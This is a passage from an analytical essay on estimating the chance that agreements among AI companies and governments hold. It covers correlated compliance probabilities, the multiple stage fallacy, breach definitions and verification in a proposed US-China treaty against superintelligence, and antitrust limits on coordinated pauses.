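| The other four under pressure, after a leader misses: 0.60 or 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.90 or 0.92 |

If all six must comply, the forecaster should spend any extra effort on estimating how reliable the other four companies are while the White House is pressing them. If five are enough, it is more useful to study what happens when that pressure stops.

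Making the first four changes together gives 0.40 if they are all pessimistic and 0.87 if they are all optimistic. The lower figure is below the bound of 0.56 because the bounds assume that the compliance rates are correct, and the pessimistic inputs lower those rates. A forecaster should therefore report both ranges and explain that the first covers doubt about the inputs, while the bounds cover doubt about how the companies' conduct is linked.

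The wording could matter more than any single input. Suppose that only a formal audit firm counts, and that this lowers the chances that Anthropic and OpenAI each comply to 0.90 with pressure and 0.85 without it. Suppose it also lowers the chance for each of the other four, when both leaders comply, to 0.80 with pressure and 0.50 without it. The chance that all six comply then falls from 0.68 to 0.27.

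### What changes for a mutual slowdown

A slowdown has to last, and a company may join only if it expects the others to, whereas it can hire an auditor whatever its rivals do and only has to do so once. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead attributes this to the fact that none could be confident the others would follow.

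The forecaster now has to ask what each company will expect of the others, and to repeat the estimate for each period of the agreement. Suppose that six companies agree to slow down for a year. In each quarter there is a 0.1 chance that a developer outside the agreement releases a model as capable as theirs. Each company keeps to the slowdown with probability 0.97 in a quarter without such a release and 0.70 in a quarter with one. Within a quarter the companies act independently, and one quarter has no effect on the next. The chance that all six hold for one quarter is:

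0.9 × 0.97⁶ + 0.1 × 0.70⁶ ≈ 0.761

The probability that all the companies comply for the whole year is 0.761⁴, or about 0.34. Each company's compliance rate for the year is 0.79, so the product of the rates is 0.24, and the bounds, 0 and 0.79, are too far apart to be of much use.

In this example, better compliance in ordinary quarters helps most. Raising each company's chance of keeping the commitment in those quarters from 0.97 to 0.98 increases the chance that the agreement holds from 0.34 to 0.43. Raising each company's chance from 0.70 to 0.90 in quarters with an outside release increases it only to 0.42, because such quarters are rare.

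The slowdown may also fail to achieve its purpose if an outsider catches up, even if all six companies keep their word. The chance of a year with no outside release is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. But a year in which all six companies hold is probably one in which no outside release put pressure on them, so given that they hold, the chance of no release is 0.94. The chance that all six hold is 0.34, so the chance that they hold and there is no outside release is 0.34 × 0.94, or 0.32. Multiplying 0.34 by 0.66 instead would give 0.22, which is too low because it treats the two events as independent.

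### Long chains and the dispute over AGI by 2043

Forecasters had a similar argument about the much longer chain of steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI capable and cheap enough to transform the economy. The paper divides the arrival of AGI by 2043 into necessary steps in software, hardware and politics. It gives each step a probability between 16% and 95%, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiplies these to get 0.4%.

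The probabilities of correlated steps can be multiplied if each step is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. One critic objected that only independent probabilities can be multiplied. The critic thought two of the forecast's steps were strongly correlated, namely that running an AGI would cost less than $25 an hour and that the world would massively expand its production of chips and power. The true chance of both would then be higher than the product. The forecasters agreed that the steps were correlated but said their estimates already allowed for this. They gave chip production a 46% chance given the earlier steps, and would have given it a much lower one without them.

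If the 46% is conditional, the reply is right, because the chain rule doesn't require independence. Correcting the 0.94 in the slowdown example for correlation a second time would be just as wrong.

Another critic accepted that the factors were conditional but doubted one of them. The forecasters put the chance of the first five steps at about 1%, and the chance that some disruption would then derail progress at 62%. The critic argued that if five such unlikely steps all happened by 2043, they would probably happen only just before then, leaving little time for a derailment. The forecasters replied that they meant derailments before AGI. The chain rule cannot settle this dispute, because it is about what the 62% is conditional on.

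People are also bad at estimating conditional probabilities in a long chain, even when they know the rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes this problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which implies a less than 2% chance of winning. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets implied 74%.

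*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis that Silver probably judged the later stages using his original picture of the race, when he should have imagined a race in which Trump had already survived the earlier stages. A forecaster makes the same mistake by estimating how likely the sixth company is to comply without first imagining a world in which five rivals have already complied.

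A second cause is reluctance to give very high probabilities. The Alignment Forum's *Multiple Stage Fallacy* explains that the market price implied roughly an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and, if he did, a 90% chance that he would survive the convention. Those figures might have sounded overconfident without the market. But someone who refuses to give high figures can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

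A forecaster who never goes above 0.90 can put the chance that all six companies comply well below its actual value when the companies share calm and stressful years. That chance is 0.72, but the forecaster would enter 0.90 six times and multiply to get 0.53, as if the companies were independent.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about the opposite error, which can arise when a forecaster considers many separate ways for something to happen. Suppose a forecaster lists 20 ways an agreement could collapse and gives each a 5% chance because anything lower feels reckless. If the causes are independent, the total chance of collapse is about 64%.

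It therefore helps to estimate an agreement's chance of success from a chain of compliance and, separately, its chance of failure from a list of dangers. The two should add up to 100%, so if they come out at 53% and 64%, at least one is wrong.

### Asking experts how parties are linked

A conditional probability is easier to interpret than a correlation, but how much an expert's error matters depends on which conditional probability the forecaster asks for.

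Take two companies with compliance rates of 0.9. The chance that both comply can be written in two ways:

P(both comply) = 0.9 × P(B complies | A complies)

P(both comply) = 0.9 − 0.1 × P(B complies | A breaches)

An error of 0.1 in an expert's answer about B makes the result wrong by 0.09 if the question assumed that A complies, but by only 0.01 if it assumed that A breaches. When breaches are rare, it is therefore better to ask, "Suppose you learn that Google missed the deadline. How likely is it that Meta met it?"

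Asking both questions lets the forecaster check whether an expert's answers are consistent. If A has a 0.9 chance of complying, and the expert gives B a 0.9 chance overall and 0.6 after a breach by A, then B's chance after A complies has to be about 0.93. If the expert instead gives 0.9 for that last chance, the answers are inconsistent, because the two conditional figures imply an overall chance of 0.87. The forecaster can point this out and let the expert decide which answer to change.

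Answers about pairs of companies don't determine the chance that all six comply, so the forecaster should also ask experts about the whole group: "In 100 Decembers like this one, how often would no company miss the deadline, how often would exactly one, and so on?" The answers must agree with each company's individual miss rate. If six companies each miss 10% of the time, there would be 60 misses in 100 Decembers. An expert who expects 90 Decembers with no misses and 10 with exactly one has accounted for only 10 of those 60 misses.

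Experts should also explain why they imagined Google missing the deadline. One may have pictured a shortage of auditors, and another a quarrel among Google's lawyers. Only the shortage is a reason to lower the estimate for Meta. If the experts disagree for this reason, the forecaster should add the shortage to the list of shared causes and ask again about each case separately.

### What the parties have to settle in advance

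Some of the uncertainty comes from the agreement itself, and better drafting could reduce it. For example, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once notified. The developers then analyse the danger, put safeguards in place, and resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

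The other proposal is a treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it was safe to do so, possibly for decades.

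**The agreement must define a breach.** Otherwise, each party can believe that it complied and that the other cheated. Coordinated pausing covers "related" research, so a developer could carry on by deciding that its own research was different. The MIRI draft instead prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a count of the calculations used in training. It treats unauthorised training above that limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

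A fixed limit on training computation can become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. After two years at that pace, a permitted training run could achieve what now takes nine times as much computation. The danger could grow even if every country kept to the limit, which is one reason the draft agreement also restricts research.

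An estimate needs to include every party that could spoil the result, because leaving one out assumes that it is certain to show restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

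The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why wide membership is not enough. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The treaty has largely worked if its aim was to keep the number of nuclear states low, but it has failed several times if a single new nuclear state counts as failure. The MIRI draft has the stricter aim, because its authors believe that one superintelligence anywhere could be catastrophic.

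**The other parties can deter a breach only if they would discover it before the response window closes.** According to Business Standard, auditors under the Accord report to a committee of the company's own board, which may help the company correct a fault but doesn't make the fault visible to its rivals.

The MIRI draft provides much more visibility. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. If each side's inspectors independently missed 10% of violations, both would miss only 1%. But both would work from the same list of approved techniques, so a dangerous technique on that list could get past both.

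**The parties need to know in advance how a breach will be handled.** Otherwise, they can't predict the consequences of cheating or of being falsely accused. The MIRI draft provides for a dispute process before "Protective Actions". Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. A country could still break the treaty openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place might let it move quickly, whereas rebuilding from nothing could take a decade or more. They accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI.

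In coordinated pausing, one failed test stops several developers, so a mistaken result is disruptive. Suppose six developers each test four safe models a year, and each test has an independent 1% chance of wrongly finding a danger. The chance of at least one needless pause in a year is then 21%. The agreement also needs a way to end a pause. Anthropic wrote in its June essay on AI that improves itself that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

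**An agreement must state how the parties will respond to shocks that hit all of them.** Without a plan, each party must decide alone and under pressure whether the agreement still makes sense, and several may leave at once. A sudden improvement in algorithms would be such a shock for the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance would suddenly make every hidden cluster more dangerous.

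The draft lets the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the old limits return unless the United States and China both approve the change. An estimate for the treaty therefore has to include the chance that both governments agree in an emergency, as well as the chance that they obey the rules.

### Whether the companies may legally agree

Competing companies that agree to stop work also need legal permission. American antitrust law prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering its justification. Felstead warns that a pause could count as such an agreement, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

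The legal risk depends on which version of coordinated pausing the companies choose. If each pauses voluntarily, under public pressure, the risk is low because they have no agreement. A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest. Having each company contract separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

The other requirements (commitment, notification, verification and penalties) make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help prove that the companies had an agreement. Even if a court were willing to hear a justification, safety might not be enough. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company would still risk years of litigation and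 triple damages.

The uncertainty may affect much milder forms of cooperation too. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors.

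A forecaster should treat legal risk as a shared cause of failure and count it once. If there is a 10% chance that a court strikes down a pact among six companies, and the pact would otherwise hold with probability 0.68, its overall probability of holding is 0.9 × 0.68, or about 0.61. Including the legal risk in each company's compliance rate and then multiplying the rates would count it six times.

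Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy. The law would also move much of the responsibility for compliance from the companies to their governments.

### Two signatures, many developers

A treaty between the United States and China would have only two signatories, but the MIRI draft also requires each country to prevent every company and person in its jurisdiction from breaking the rules. An estimate for each government therefore has to cover both whether it will try to enforce the treaty and whether its developers will obey.

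Suppose, for illustration, that each country has four developers able to spoil the result. Each government enforces the treaty with probability 0.95, independently of the other. If it does, each of its developers obeys with probability 0.98, and if it doesn't, all four breach. The chance that both governments try is 0.90, but the chance that both governments try and all eight developers obey is lower:

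0.95² × 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.77

A pact among the same eight developers, without governments to enforce it, could be less likely to hold than the treaty. Each developer's overall compliance rate under the treaty is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. If the developers kept that rate under the pact but acted independently, all eight would comply with probability 0.56. The treaty is more likely to hold because several developers depend on the same government's enforcement, so most breaches happen together when a government stops enforcing it.

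This advantage disappears if the agreement can survive one breach. The pact then succeeds with probability 0.90 and the treaty with 0.89. Government enforcement may make each developer more reliable than a voluntary pact would, but that is a separate benefit and needs its own evidence.

Counting developers may still leave out an important party. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates signing a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear safeguards. Governments could also become developers. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist today, but that this may change as governments recognise what superintelligence could do for them. A government that ran such a project would be breaking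 the treaty it was responsible for enforcing, and a good record of controlling private companies would be little help in estimating that risk.
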